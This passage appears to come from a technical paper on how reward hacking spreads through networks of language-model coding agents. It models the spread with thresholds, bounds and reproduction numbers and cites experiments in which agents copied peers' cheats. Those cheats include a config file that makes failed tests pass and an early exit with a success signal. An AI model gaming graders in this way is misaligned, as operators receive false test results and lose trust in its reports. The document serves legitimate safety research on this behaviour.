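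To prove the bound is valid, suppose one of the counted agents doesn't cheat in some final state. Take the first such agent that step 2 added. It isn't a seed, so step 2 added it because agents counted earlier gave it enough support, and those agents all cheat in this final state. No rival can reach it, so it must be undecided. But an undecided agent with enough support for cheating can still cheat, so the state isn't final after all.

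With one rival, this is the two-step method, and the bound is exact. The bound is also exact when the rivals can replace each other in the way described above.

In the six-agent network, reporting can reach X and A, and honest work can reach X, B, C and D. Neither can reach H, so the lower bound is one, but the smallest spread is two. The method leaves A out of the count because X might report, and B because X might work honestly, even though X can't do both.

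Considering X's options separately gives a better bound. Once X's choice is fixed, only one rival can spread, and the bound is two if X works honestly and four if it reports. The smaller bound, two, is valid whatever X does and equals the true smallest spread. But each additional agent with two options doubles the number of cases, so the method soon becomes impractical.

The simple bound can be far too low. In the 1,000-agent network built from 10 questions and 30 residents, the bound is one even when no suitable plan exists and at least 912 agents must cheat.

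On other networks the simple bound is good enough to act on. Suppose the lead programmer in a team of 60 cheats, and 40 colleagues read only the lead's work and will cheat after seeing one example. No rival example can reach them, so the bound is at least 41. No schedule can bring the number of cheaters below that, so to lower it further the operator must give some of the 40 something else to read.

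If an operator finds a run whose number of cheaters equals the lower bound, that number is the exact smallest spread.

Apt and Markakis suggested looking for classes of networks in which a fast algorithm always comes within a constant factor of the smallest spread, such as networks where the number of links per person resembles that in real networks. Limiting how many agents each agent reads doesn't make such an algorithm possible, because the proof from 3-SAT still works when no agent reads more than four others.

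### Estimating the average

If agents act in a random order and respond to their peers with certain probabilities, each final state has a probability. The operator can then estimate the average spread by running the team repeatedly.

Suppose the operator makes T independent runs and records the share of agents that cheat in each. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of these shares is off by γ or more:

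P(error ≥ γ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2Tγ²).

For an error of 5 percentage points, γ is 0.05. The right-hand side falls below 1% once T reaches 1,060, so 1,060 runs are enough to estimate the mean share to within 5 percentage points with 99% confidence. The formula doesn't depend on the number of agents, the number of behaviours or the shape of the network. To get within 1 percentage point, the operator would need about 26,500 runs.

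An error of five percentage points may still be a lot. In a network of 10,000 agents it amounts to 500 agents, which is too large to be useful for a cheat that usually spreads to three. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2015) therefore ask for an error that is small relative to the average spread. Their guarantee needs a number of runs that grows with n², because the average may be as low as one agent. For a network of 1,000 agents whose average could be that low, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 265 million runs to estimate the average within 10% with 99% confidence. The number of runs still grows polynomially, but this many is hardly practical with language models.

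When rivals compete, the simulation runs must also match the real timing. If all simulated agents are equally fast, the average may differ from that of a team in which the cheaters finish first.

Simulating the agents reduces the computation needed for each run. Baumann and Starnini measured how likely a language model was to share a post, given how many contacts it had and how many of them had shared the post. They then replaced each call to the model with a random draw from the measured probabilities, which let them simulate any number of cascades without further calls.

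The average is then only as accurate as the measurements. When Baumann and Starnini replaced the separate response curves for agents with different numbers of contacts with one averaged curve, the simulation missed a large cascade, in which one post spread from fewer than 2% of the agents to about 73% on a sparse network of actual language models. More runs with the averaged curve would have made the estimate more precise but would not have corrected this error.

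The average across runs can be correct and still not match the outcome of any run. If half the runs end with 5% of agents cheating and half with 95%, the average is 50%, but no run ends near 50%. Banerjee and Moghaddas found a similar split when they repeatedly simulated 30 agents deciding whether to believe a claim. For claims of intermediate plausibility, the outcomes formed two separate groups under identical conditions, one with few believers and one with many. An operator should therefore keep the result of every run, not just the average. The operator can also use the same 1,060 runs that gave the average to estimate the probability of exceeding any chosen number of cheaters, to within 5 percentage points.

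### Why the exact average is hard to compute

The average spread is easy to estimate, but computing it exactly is *#P-hard*. The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, which ask how many solutions there are instead of whether one exists. A fast method for any #P-hard problem would also give a fast method for every problem in NP, because counting the solutions shows whether there are any.

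*Scalable Influence Maximization in Social Networks under the Linear Threshold Model* (Chen, Yuan and Zhang, 2010) proved this for a single behaviour with random thresholds, even with only one seed. The proof uses a simpler process, which Kempe and colleagues had shown gives each outcome the same probability as the threshold process does. Each agent picks at most one of its in-neighbours at random, with a probability equal to that neighbour's weight. An agent cheats if following the picks back from it leads to a seed.

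Suppose agent 1 reads a seed, agent 2 reads both the seed and agent 1, and every weight is w. The average number of cheaters is

1 + 2w + w².

The 1 stands for the seed, 2w for the two direct routes from the seed, and w² for the route to agent 2 through agent 1. The coefficients count the routes of each length that visit no agent twice. If we could quickly compute the average for enough different values of w, we could solve for the coefficients and so count such routes in any network, which is a #P-hard problem.

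Loops in the network make the average spread hard to compute exactly. If work passes in one direction only, as in a pipeline where each agent reads only earlier ones, Chen and colleagues compute the exact average in time proportional to the size of the network. Each agent's probability of cheating is then the weighted sum of its in-neighbours' probabilities, so the probabilities can be calculated in order from the start of the pipeline to the end. Removing loops doesn't make the smallest spread easier to compute, because the network in the hardness proof from 3-SAT has no loops either.

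The spread can also be computed exactly on long, narrow networks. *Linear-Time Exact Computation of Influence Spread on Bounded-Pathwidth Graphs* (Nakamura, 2026) gives a method for a model in which each adopter passes the behaviour along each link with a fixed probability. Its running time is proportional to the size of the network times ω² · 2^(ω²), where the pathwidth ω measures how wide the network is when laid out along a line. The factor 2^(ω²) is about 34 million at a pathwidth of 5 and about 10^30 at 10, so the method is useful only for very narrow networks.

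Sampling does not work for estimating the smallest spread, because the only run with few cheaters may be too rare to appear in the sample. It does work for the average, since a rare run has almost no effect on it.

### Rare cascades

Rare runs may also be the dangerous ones. If none of the 1,060 runs contains a large cascade, the probability of one is below about 0.3% (3/1,060) with 95% confidence. A rate of 0.2% is compatible with that result, and at that rate a team that works on 10,000 tasks could still have 20 large cascades.

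Tests of single models have the same problem. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send it billions. As a partial remedy, they measure how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, even if none appears, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Applying this method to teams would require estimating the probability of a large cascade from each of many starting situations, and each estimate would take many runs.

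The first cheat may also be rare. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) calculate the chance of at least one spontaneous failure among many independent decisions. If each decision has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a cheat, a million decisions have about a 99.995% chance of producing at least one, and will produce ten on average. Wu and colleagues warn that failures may cluster if agents share a prompt or a model version. A thousand runs with the same prompt could therefore miss a weakness that another prompt would expose in many agents at once.

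### Reproduction numbers

Epidemiologists summarise the early growth of an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects when almost everyone else is still susceptible. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) derives such a number for a false claim spreading among language model agents. An agent in the model has not encountered the claim, has received it without repeating it, is repeating it, or has rejected it.

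In the simplest version, every agent has k neighbours and every link delivers the same exposure τ while the sender repeats the claim. Let q be the probability that exposure leads an agent to repeat the claim, allowing for agents that already hold a correction. Then

R = qτk.

If R is below 1, each agent that repeats the false claim persuades fewer than one other on average, so a small outbreak tends to die out. If R is above 1, the outbreak tends to grow at first. When agents differ, R is the spectral radius of a matrix whose entries give the average number of times one agent leads another to adopt the false claim. The spectral radius is the factor by which the number of new adopters eventually multiplies from one generation to the next.

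Links also help agents correct one another, so Niu and colleagues add a requirement for accuracy. Each agent takes a majority vote between its own answer and those of its neighbours. If each answer independently has a 65% chance of being correct and the vote must be right 90% of the time, each agent needs at least 16 neighbours. With τ = 0.12 and q = 1/3, R stays below 1 as long as each agent has fewer than 25 neighbours, so 16 to 24 neighbours satisfy both conditions. With q = 2/3, the limit falls to 12.5, which is below the 16 needed for accuracy, so no network satisfies both.

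This conflict depends on each new link adding exposure. If each sender instead divides a fixed amount of attention among its recipients, adding recipients weakens each link, and R is the same for sparse and dense networks.

A value of R below 1 doesn't guarantee containment. Niu and colleagues simulated 21,000 outbreaks among 32 agents and counted an outbreak as a cascade if at least seven agents repeated the claim. This happened in 4.6% of runs at R = 0.64, and in 19.6% at R = 1.2, with more links. Wu and colleagues use a measure similar to R and show that when it is below 1, the average size of an outbreak, including its first agent, is about 1/(1 − R). At R = 0.64, this is about 2.8 agents, so a cascade of seven or more is well above the average size.

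An early count above 1 doesn't guarantee a large cascade either. Niu and colleagues also ran six copies of the model grok-4.3, each with a private source of stated reliability, and made one of them assert a false answer. When all six could read one another, the first agent persuaded 1.67 others on average. The error then stopped spreading, because only two of the six had a private source less reliable than the false report, and the others never accepted it.

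The reproduction number can also miss cascades that take more than one cheater to start. Suppose 1,000 agents sit in a circle, and each has a threshold of 1/2 and reads the two nearest agents on each side, giving each a weight of 1/4. A single cheater persuades nobody, so a reproduction number measured with one cheater is zero. But two adjacent cheaters persuade the agents next to them, and the cheating spreads around the whole circle. Baumann and Starnini saw a similar effect in a network where agents had five contacts on average. Depending on the post, 6% to 21% of the agents had to share it from the start for it to reach half the network.

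The spread also depends on which agents are linked. Banerjee and Moghaddas compared networks with the same average number of neighbours per agent. Claims spread to 67% of agents on average in the clustered network, where an agent's neighbours were often neighbours of each other, and to 43% when the links were mostly random. If q and τ are the same for every link, the formula of Niu and colleagues can't give the clustered network a higher R than the random one. Every agent in the clustered network has the same number of neighbours, so the network's spectral radius is the smallest possible for that average.

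In this model, each agent rejects the claim at its own fixed rate, and its rejection doesn't encourage other agents to reject it. Because corrections don't spread, the model leaves out the competition between claim and correction that makes the smallest spread hard to compute.

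## Do AI agents respond to their peers by thresholds?

Under the rule of Apt and Markakis, an agent can adopt a behaviour once it reaches its threshold but never before, however many chances it gets. Several groups tested this on AI agents in 2026 by varying the number of peers who had set an example. More examples usually made adoption more likely, as a threshold rule would suggest. But the probability rarely jumped from 0 to 1 at a particular number of examples, and a single sentence in the prompt could change the number at which it rose.

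### A curve instead of a step

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, asked agents to choose between two opinions, such as gun control and gun rights, or pizza and pasta. Each agent saw a list of the other agents in its group, typically 49, with the opinion each supported. It then had to name the opinion it wanted to support. The prompt contained no instruction to follow the majority. The experiment covered nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions.

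Let m be the share of the group that supports opinion A minus the share that supports opinion B. It runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to 1, when everyone supports A. For almost every model and pair, the probability that an agent chose A fitted the same formula:

P(m) = ½ · {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through the origin. β measures conformity. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more steeply the probability rises with the size of the majority. h measures the model's own bias towards A.

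If β is 2 and h is 0.2, the agent chooses A half the time when 40% of the group supports A, because m is then −0.2 and cancels the bias. It chooses A 17% of the time when 20% of the group supports it, and 83% of the time when 60% does. With a β of 10, the last two figures would be 0.03% and 99.97%, so the agent would behave almost as if it had a fixed threshold at 40%. The curve approaches a true threshold as β grows, but the probability never reaches 0 or 1 for any finite β.

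The curve stayed S-shaped across five wordings of the prompt, three settings for the randomness of the model's output, and group sizes from 20 to 500. But the fitted values shifted somewhat with the wording, and the bias tended to shrink in larger groups, which moves the midpoint towards an even split.

This is good evidence that language models follow majorities without being told to. However, supporting an opinion is a much smaller step than breaking a rule. Also, each supporter of B cancels one supporter of A in the formula, which can't happen in the model of Apt and Markakis.

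### Number or fraction

In those groups, every agent saw all the others. Agents in a network read different numbers of peers, so it matters whether they respond to the number of peers who set an example or to the fraction who do. Baumann and Starnini tested this with a small open model, mistral:7b. They gave it a prompt with a description of a social media user who tries to maximise engagement, a short political post, and the information that m of the k peers the user follows supported the post. The agent answered yes or no to sharing it. They asked each question 200 times, for 147 values of k between 1 and 155, which took about two million queries for each of four posts.

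When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the same fraction, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The next table shows how many sharers it took to bring the agent's probability of sharing to one half.

| Contacts | Fraction needed | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | about 6–7 |
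| 50 | 18–29% | about 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | about 12–18 |

The agents therefore followed neither a fixed fraction nor a fixed number. The model of Apt and Markakis can allow for this on a given network, because each agent can have its own threshold, but it becomes a problem when an operator changes the network. Suppose an agent reads 20 peers and has a threshold of 30%, or six examples. If the operator gives it 30 more peers to read, it would need 15 examples under a fixed 30% threshold, but for some posts the measured number is only nine.

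The content of the post mattered most when agents had few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the post, the agent shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun" 82% of the time and "Migration must be stopped" 2% of the time.

For agents with many contacts, the probability sometimes dipped slightly as more of those contacts shared. This violates the assumption that more sharing contacts never lower the probability, but the running maximum used earlier for agents that grow suspicious of a popular trick also handles this case.

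A response curve measured in one setting can give badly misleading predictions in another. Baumann and Starnini took the response of an agent with 155 contacts and gave it to every agent in networks where most had only a few. When they matched the response by the fraction of contacts spreading a post, a post that started with 0.5% of the agents, the smallest group they tried, reached at least half of every network. When they used the number of contacts instead, the post hardly spread beyond the agents that started it.

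Simulations using the full set of curves closely reproduced cascades among 1,000 live agents on three kinds of network, except that two posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. Baumann and Starnini point out that this agreement is to be expected. Their agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so the curves described them completely. A coding agent also sees the code, its author's name and the test results, and its response may depend on all of these.

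### Moving the threshold with a sentence

Banerjee and Moghaddas measured how far such details can shift a threshold. Each agent read a forecast, for example that it would be 22°C in Boston the next day, learned how many of its ten peers had accepted it, and then had to accept or decline it. Banerjee and Moghaddas calculated the probability of each answer from the model's internal scores instead of asking repeatedly. They defined the threshold as the number of accepting peers at which an agent is as likely to accept the forecast as to decline it.

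To adopt a plausible forecast, Qwen2.5-3B needed three peers if they were described as professional meteorologists, but 9.4 (interpolated between whole numbers) if they were described as known for spreading rumours. In Apt and Markakis's model, one meteorologist therefore has about three times the weight of one rumour-spreader. But each prompt described all ten peers in the same way, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent that sees peers of both kinds adds up their weights, as the adoption rule requires.

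The threshold also depended on the claim. With a second model, Mistral-7B, it was 2.1 peers for a forecast of 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C. A sentence about the meteorologists' track record could shift the threshold by up to 8.9 peers out of ten.

These effects were roughly additive. Banerjee and Moghaddas tested all 27 combinations of three claims, three kinds of source and three personalities. Adding a separate adjustment for each factor to an overall average accounted for 92% of the variation in thresholds with Qwen2.5-3B and 80% with Mistral-7B. An operator might therefore get reasonable estimates of thresholds in many situations without measuring every combination.

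Agents given a sceptical personality declined even plausible forecasts that all ten peers had accepted, while a credulous agent adopted even implausible ones after one peer had. But these personality descriptions were themselves instructions about how to treat peers. The sceptical agents had instructions to give peer opinion little weight or to demand a very strong consensus, and even the default agent had an instruction to tend to accept what enough trusted peers accept, unless it is clearly false. The S-shaped response may partly result from the agent following that instruction. The experiment is better evidence that an operator can set an agent's threshold than that agents have stable thresholds of their own.

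### Copying a cheat

Unlike accepting a forecast, cheating on a test violates the agents' instructions. In Experiment 16, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the shared record, using 78 agents for each combination of model and number.

| Model | No cheat | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

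One example produced most of the effect in all three models, so single-contact adoption describes many of these agents fairly well. If we assume that seeing more examples never makes an agent less likely to cheat, we can also read the table as a distribution of thresholds. For gpt-4.1, 9% of agents needed no example, 77% needed exactly one, 8% needed two or three, and 6% needed more than three or would never cheat. For gpt-5.6-terra, about a third of agents needed more than three or would never cheat.

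More agents stayed honest after three examples of cheating than would have if each example had given every agent another independent chance to cheat. One example led about half of the gpt-5.6-terra agents that would otherwise have stayed honest to cheat. If a second and a third had each led half of the remaining honest agents to cheat, 89% would have cheated after three examples, but only 68% did. Some of the resistance therefore seems to come from something that repetition doesn't change, perhaps the particular programming problem.

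The first column fits the model of Apt and Markakis poorly, because in that model an agent that reads others never acts without an example. Vaid traced much of this spontaneous cheating to one sentence, which told agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. In Experiment 2, teams of 4 and 16 agents received this sentence and started with an empty record, and 133 of 408 agents cheated in the first round. Experiment 3 isolated the sentence. With no example in view, 30 of the 68 single agents that received it cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when Vaid left it out. In the model, an agent that cheats spontaneously is a seed, so a harmless-looking explanation of the grading created many seeds at once.

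The influence of an example also depended on how it was presented. Agents copied a cheat more readily when it was labelled "accepted" than when it was labelled "rejected", although most copied a rejected one too. In Experiment 4, all 84 agents copied a cheat when it appeared as a teammate's work, compared with 72 of 84 when the same code appeared as their own earlier attempt. When Vaid compared cheats from different authors, 48 of 84 agents copied one that another agent had written, and only 11 of 84 copied one prepared for the experiment. In Experiment 1, an anonymous snippet of cheating code modestly raised cheating among single agents, from 4 to 12 out of 60, and attributing the snippet to a teammate made no difference.

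Apt and Markakis assign a weight to each pair of agents. These results suggest that for coding agents the weight depends on the individual submission, so the same teammate can be persuasive in one round and not in the next.

In Experiment 15, Vaid repeated the comparison with more models. An accepted cheat increased cheating in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open models. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated in 84 trials, though its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 3.5% (at 95% confidence).

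### A different cheat and a different ranking

Evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic's models resist bad examples better than OpenAI's. Hu and colleagues found that OpenAI's models resisted them better. They trained small open models on programming tasks with a flawed grading system until the models learned to bypass it. One of the trained agents added a configuration file that made failed tests appear as passes. Another ended the program with a success signal before any test could fail.

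A fresh agent then saw three, five or ten of the trained agent's passing solutions to other problems, and wrote a solution to a new one. Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a cheat only if it contained a known bypass, passed the flawed grader and failed a strict one. They tested 14 models on 163 problems, three times each. These are some of the results for the agent that used the configuration file:

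| Model of the fresh agent | 3 solutions | 5 solutions | 10 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The two experiments used different versions of the models and different cheats. Vaid's instructions also explicitly banned cheating, while the prompt that Hu and colleagues gave the fresh agents didn't mention it. Any of these differences could explain the reversal. An operator therefore can't safely assume that a response measured for one model in one setting will hold for another model or setting.

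An agent's response to its peers can change within one task. GPT-5.5 almost never cheated on its first attempt. When that attempt failed and the agent could revise its code after reading the error messages, it used a bypass in about 15% of cases with three example solutions and 25% with ten. Low rates may also reflect a lack of skill, since an agent has to understand a bypass before it can copy one.

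Resistance to one kind of message didn't carry over to another. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B never copied the configuration file from example code. But it cheated on 13% of the problems when the same trained agent wrote a plan for it to follow, and on 37% when both agents could also revise their work after each failure.

The examples can also become more persuasive as they spread. Hu and colleagues ran chains in which each agent saw only the passing solutions of the one before it. On difficult problems, successive copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro added comments that justified ending the program early, and these justifications grew more frequent and more convincing. Given five example solutions, Qwen3-235B cheated 12% of the time when they came from the original agent and 67% when they came from the sixth agent in such a chain. A model with fixed weights and thresholds does not account for this change, so a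 bound based on measurements of the original code could be too low.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating grows along a chain. Suppose each agent sees k passing solutions, of which a small share x are cheats. The chance that it sees one cheat is about kx, and the chance that it sees several is negligible. Let p be the probability that the agent cheats after seeing exactly one, and let s be the probability that it passes without cheating after seeing none. If agents never cheat spontaneously, the share of cheats among the solutions it passes on is about kpx/s. The share is therefore multiplied at each step by

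R = kp/s.

With k = 5 and p = 10%, the share falls by more than a third at each step if honest attempts succeed 80% of the time (R = 0.625), but doubles if they succeed only 25% of the time (R = 2). Honest successes matter because they take up places among the examples the next agent sees. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on difficult problems, Hu and colleagues estimated R at 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) when the cheat came with a justification, and below 1 when it did not.

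Like other reproduction numbers, R describes only the start of an outbreak, and it does not measure cheating that spreads only when agents see several cheats at once.

### Thresholds drawn by lot

The threshold model can still apply even though the measured responses are probabilities. Baumann and Starnini show that a gradual response can be equivalent to a fixed threshold chosen at random for the agent before the behaviour starts to spread.

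Suppose an agent gets one chance to adopt a behaviour each time its number of examples rises by one. Let f(j) be the probability that it adopts the behaviour at j examples if it hasn't done so before. The probability that it has adopted the behaviour by the time it has m examples is

F(m) = 1 − (1 − f(1)) · (1 − f(2)) · … · (1 − f(m)).

If the first three chances are 10%, 20% and 50%, then F is 10% after one example, 28% after two and 64% after three. An agent would behave exactly the same way if it drew a threshold of one with probability 10%, two with 18%, three with 36%, and a higher one otherwise. F never decreases, even if f decreases at high counts.

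Each run with such agents is therefore also a run of a network with fixed thresholds. For a single harmful behaviour, the method for the largest spread gives the exact outcome if we know the thresholds drawn for that run. The operator doesn't know them in advance, and the next run will have different ones. The operator can still use the distribution of thresholds, provided that it is measured with the same model, prompt, kind of example and number of peers that the agents will have.

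The equivalence also fails if agents get repeated chances to respond to the same examples. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of copying a cheat each time it looks at the record. If the record doesn't change, the probability that the agent has copied the cheat after 100 looks is 63%. An agent with a fixed threshold would copy it at the first look or not at all.

### Why the worst case tells us so little

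The largest spread is the maximum over all possible sequences of events, however unlikely, so an agent with any non-zero chance of cheating after a single example has a worst-case threshold of one example. The method then adds every agent that reads a cheater, every agent that reads one of those, and so on. If every agent is connected to a seed in this way, the largest spread is the whole network.

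In a network of 256 agents with one seed, where each agent reads six others and six others read it, the largest possible spread is 256 whether one example leads an agent to cheat 96% of the time or once in 100,000 times. That bound is a realistic warning at the higher rate, but at the lower rate, if each reader gets one chance, the seed will have any imitators in only about one in 17,000 runs. If agents can also cheat spontaneously, as some of Vaid's did, the links no longer affect the bound, which becomes the number of agents that have any chance of cheating.

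The smallest spread also becomes uninformative. If every agent other than the seeds has some chance of declining each time, they could all decline in the same run, so the smallest spread is just the number of seeds. The calculation is no longer NP-hard because the answer is trivial.

To get a useful upper bound, an operator has to ignore sufficiently unlikely events. One way is to choose a small probability ε and set each agent's threshold at the lowest number of examples for which F exceeds ε. The chance that a given agent draws a lower threshold is then at most ε, and the chance that at least one of n agents does is at most nε. The method for the largest spread therefore gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − nε.

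For 256 agents and a bound that holds 99% of the time, ε is about 0.004%. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 77,000 trials with no cheating. Baumann and Starnini made 200 queries for each combination, which could rule out only rates above about 1.5%. That is enough to predict a typical cascade but not to rule out a rare one.

The operator needs far fewer trials if the network can tolerate a few unexpected cheaters. Suppose that in the network of 256 agents, the chance that an agent cheats after seeing up to three examples is at most 0.1%. About 3,000 trials without a cheat would support this. If the agents draw their thresholds independently, the chance that three or more of them draw a threshold of three or less is about 0.2%. If fewer than three do, they and the seed make at most three cheaters. Every other agent needs to see at least four examples before it cheats,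 so the cheating spreads no further.

The draws may not be independent if all the agents work on the same problem. The trials should therefore cover many problems, and the operator should check whether the cheating is concentrated in a few of them. Most of the models Vaid tested would fail such a test almost immediately. Claude Opus 5.5 might pass, but 84 trials are far too few to tell.

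## Do agents keep a behaviour, and do behaviours compete?

In the model of Apt and Markakis, an agent that has cheated never stops, and an agent that has reported a fault never cheats. Real agents often face the same decision again, in another task, another round or a revision of their work. Whether they make the same choice again seems to depend largely on what they can still read.

### Repeating a cheat

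In Experiment 7, Vaid gave agents two problems in a row. The shared record for the first problem either showed an accepted cheat or was empty, and the record for the second was always empty. Of the agents that had seen the accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

The agents worked on both problems in one conversation, so they could still see the first problem during the second. In Experiment 11, a new agent took over the second problem and received only the first agent's notes. The rates were then 39% and 32%, with 168 agents in each group. With groups of this size, the true difference could be anywhere from about −3 to 17 percentage points, so the notes may not have passed on the behaviour.

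An operator can therefore probably remove most of the habit by starting a new conversation for each task, but this won't help if the new agent reads files that contain the cheat. In the model's terms, an agent that cheats on one task often begins the next as a seed, unless somebody clears its context.

Agents can also stop cheating within a single task. Hu and colleagues let coding agents follow plans written by an agent that had learned to cheat. After each attempt, they asked the coding agent whether its code solved the problem or bypassed the grader, and the agent then submitted a revised version. This reduced cheating in every model they tested, though most models still cheated sometimes.

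### A consensus that outlasts its cause

A group can hold on to a behaviour even if its members could easily change their minds. Banerjee and Moghaddas measured how readily an agent adopts a weather forecast, and how readily it keeps one it already believes after some of its peers have dropped it. They then simulated 30 agents that could adopt or drop a forecast, gradually raising the share of permanent believers from zero to 40% and then lowering it back to zero. An implausible forecast needed substantial pressure to take hold, but once all the agents believed it, they kept believing it even after no permanent believers remained.

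This doesn't show that a single agent will keep a belief that its peers reject. In a full consensus, each agent reads that all its peers still accept the forecast, so nothing prompts it to reconsider.

De Marzo and colleagues studied agents that had no memory and whose prompt didn't include their own current opinion. In one experiment, a group of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Without interference, such groups moved from an even split to the first opinion. When the researchers added 35 stubborn agents that always supported the second, the group moved to that opinion and stayed there after the stubborn agents were removed. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

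The S-shaped response curve described in the previous section predicts which groups will stay put. If the current majority is m, agents with conformity β and bias h produce an average majority of tanh[β(m + h)] when they respond to it. A majority can therefore sustain itself when

m = tanh[β(m + h)].

This equation has a stable solution on the side opposite to the agents' own bias only if β is above 1 and

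|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) · artanh √(1 − 1/β).

For β = 2, the limit on h is about 0.27. Agents with β = 2 and h = 0.2 choose opinion A 69% of the time when the group is evenly split, but a majority of about 94% for B can still last a very long time. With h = 0.3, the group would drift back to A. De Marzo and colleagues checked the formula by starting groups with a 95% majority against the bias, using 20 pairs of opinions for each of nine models. The formula correctly separated the groups that kept their majority from those that returned to the favoured opinion.

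In other experiments, consensus was more fragile. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents that earn points by producing the same word as their partner. The agents chose between two words, remembered their last five interactions, and followed response probabilities measured in four language models. Once a population had settled on one word, some agents committed permanently to the other. The number needed to overturn the convention varied widely. For two pairs of words, agents based on Llama abandoned one of the conventions without any committed agents, while in seven other cases the convention gave way only when every agent was committed.

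Stubborn agents can also prevent a consensus without bringing the group to their own view. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10% of the agents stubborn cut the share of runs that reached consensus from 90.7% to 16.7% with a small Qwen model, and from 100% to 0% with a Llama model, but hardly moved the average opinion.

None of these experiments on consensus involved breaking a rule, so they are indirect evidence about cheating. They do suggest that an operator can't test a model once to learn whether it keeps the behaviours it adopts, because the same model kept one opinion and gave up another.

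### Bounds for agents that can switch

The method for finding the largest spread needs only a small change if agents can switch. It normally adds only undecided agents, but it must now also add agents that currently show a rival behaviour and could still cheat. Suppose B in the six-agent network has already settled on honest work. At most four agents can cheat if B's choice is permanent, or five if B can still copy H.

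The earlier proof still applies. The result limits how many agents *ever* cheat. The number cheating at any one moment may be smaller, because some agents may stop before others start.

Another quick calculation shows how much cheating could continue after the operator corrects the seeds. Simon and Apt call a group of agents *self-sustaining* for a behaviour if the members are all connected to one another, each has the behaviour on its menu, and each gets enough support for it from within the group. The calculation finds every agent that could belong to such a group. It starts with all agents that could cheat, except the corrected seeds, and repeatedly removes any agent whose support from the remaining ones is below its threshold. It never removes a member of a self-sustaining group, because the other members always supply enough support. If no agents remain, the cheating can't sustain itself.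 The thresholds used here should be those for *keeping* a behaviour, which may be lower than those for adopting it.

Suppose the operator corrects H in the six-agent network. A and B then have no one left to copy, so the method removes them, followed by C and D. The same happens in any network without loops. But two agents that read each other and need only one example can keep a cheat going indefinitely. A team with a shared record has many such loops, and an agent that rereads its own conversation in effect forms a loop with itself.

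The smallest spread is harder to define when agents can switch behaviours, because it refers to final states and the team may never reach one. In the ring of three agents described earlier, at least one agent always wanted to switch. Simon and Apt proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network has any combination of choices in which no agent wants to switch.

The proof combines two such rings with the problem of splitting a list of numbers. Take the numbers 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 again, and give each number an agent that can choose between two behaviours. Agent Y can adopt only the first behaviour and agent Z only the second. Both give each number agent a weight equal to its number divided by 32, and both have a threshold of 1/2. Y also replaces one of the seeds in the first ring, and Z replaces one in the second. If Y adopts its behaviour, the first ring never settles, and if Z adopts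 its behaviour, the second ring never settles.

An agent whose support exactly equals its threshold gains nothing by adopting, so it can abstain. If the numbers are split evenly, Y and Z each have a support of exactly 1/2, so both can abstain and both rings can settle. In any uneven split, one of them has a support of more than 1/2, so it adopts its behaviour and keeps its ring from settling. A stable outcome therefore exists exactly when the numbers can be split evenly.

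With two behaviours, a stable outcome always exists. Simon and Apt show this by letting one behaviour spread, then repeatedly letting agents switch to the other or drop a behaviour that no longer has enough support. The number of agents showing the second behaviour never falls, so the process soon ends in a stable outcome. A stable outcome also always exists in a network without loops, because each agent can choose after everyone it reads has chosen and never needs to reconsider.

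### Are honest work and reporting separate rivals?

The smallest spread is hard to compute only if at least two rival behaviours can keep agents from cheating without supporting each other. For coding agents, the obvious candidates are honest work and reporting the fault. Vaid counts both as "not cheating", so we can't tell from most of the results which of the two an agent chose.

*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested three models on seven software repairs, each with a real bug and a test that no correct repair could pass. An agent could alert a human, refuse, stop or carry on, but its instructions forbade editing the test. In 104 runs, the agent read that a peer had edited the test, either without penalty or with the change blocked as a violation. None of these agents copied the peer, but in 74 of the runs the instructions warned explicitly that a peer's behaviour was not permission.

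Reading about the peer's cheat may have encouraged reporting. Under the instructions that lacked this warning, Claude Fable 5.1 alerted a human in none of seven runs without news of a peer, two of seven after reading about an unpunished edit, and four of seven after reading about a blocked one. The evidence is weak, because a gap at least as wide as the one between none and four would appear about 7% of the time even if the news had no effect. A real effect would contradict the model, in which an example of cheating never leads anyone to report.

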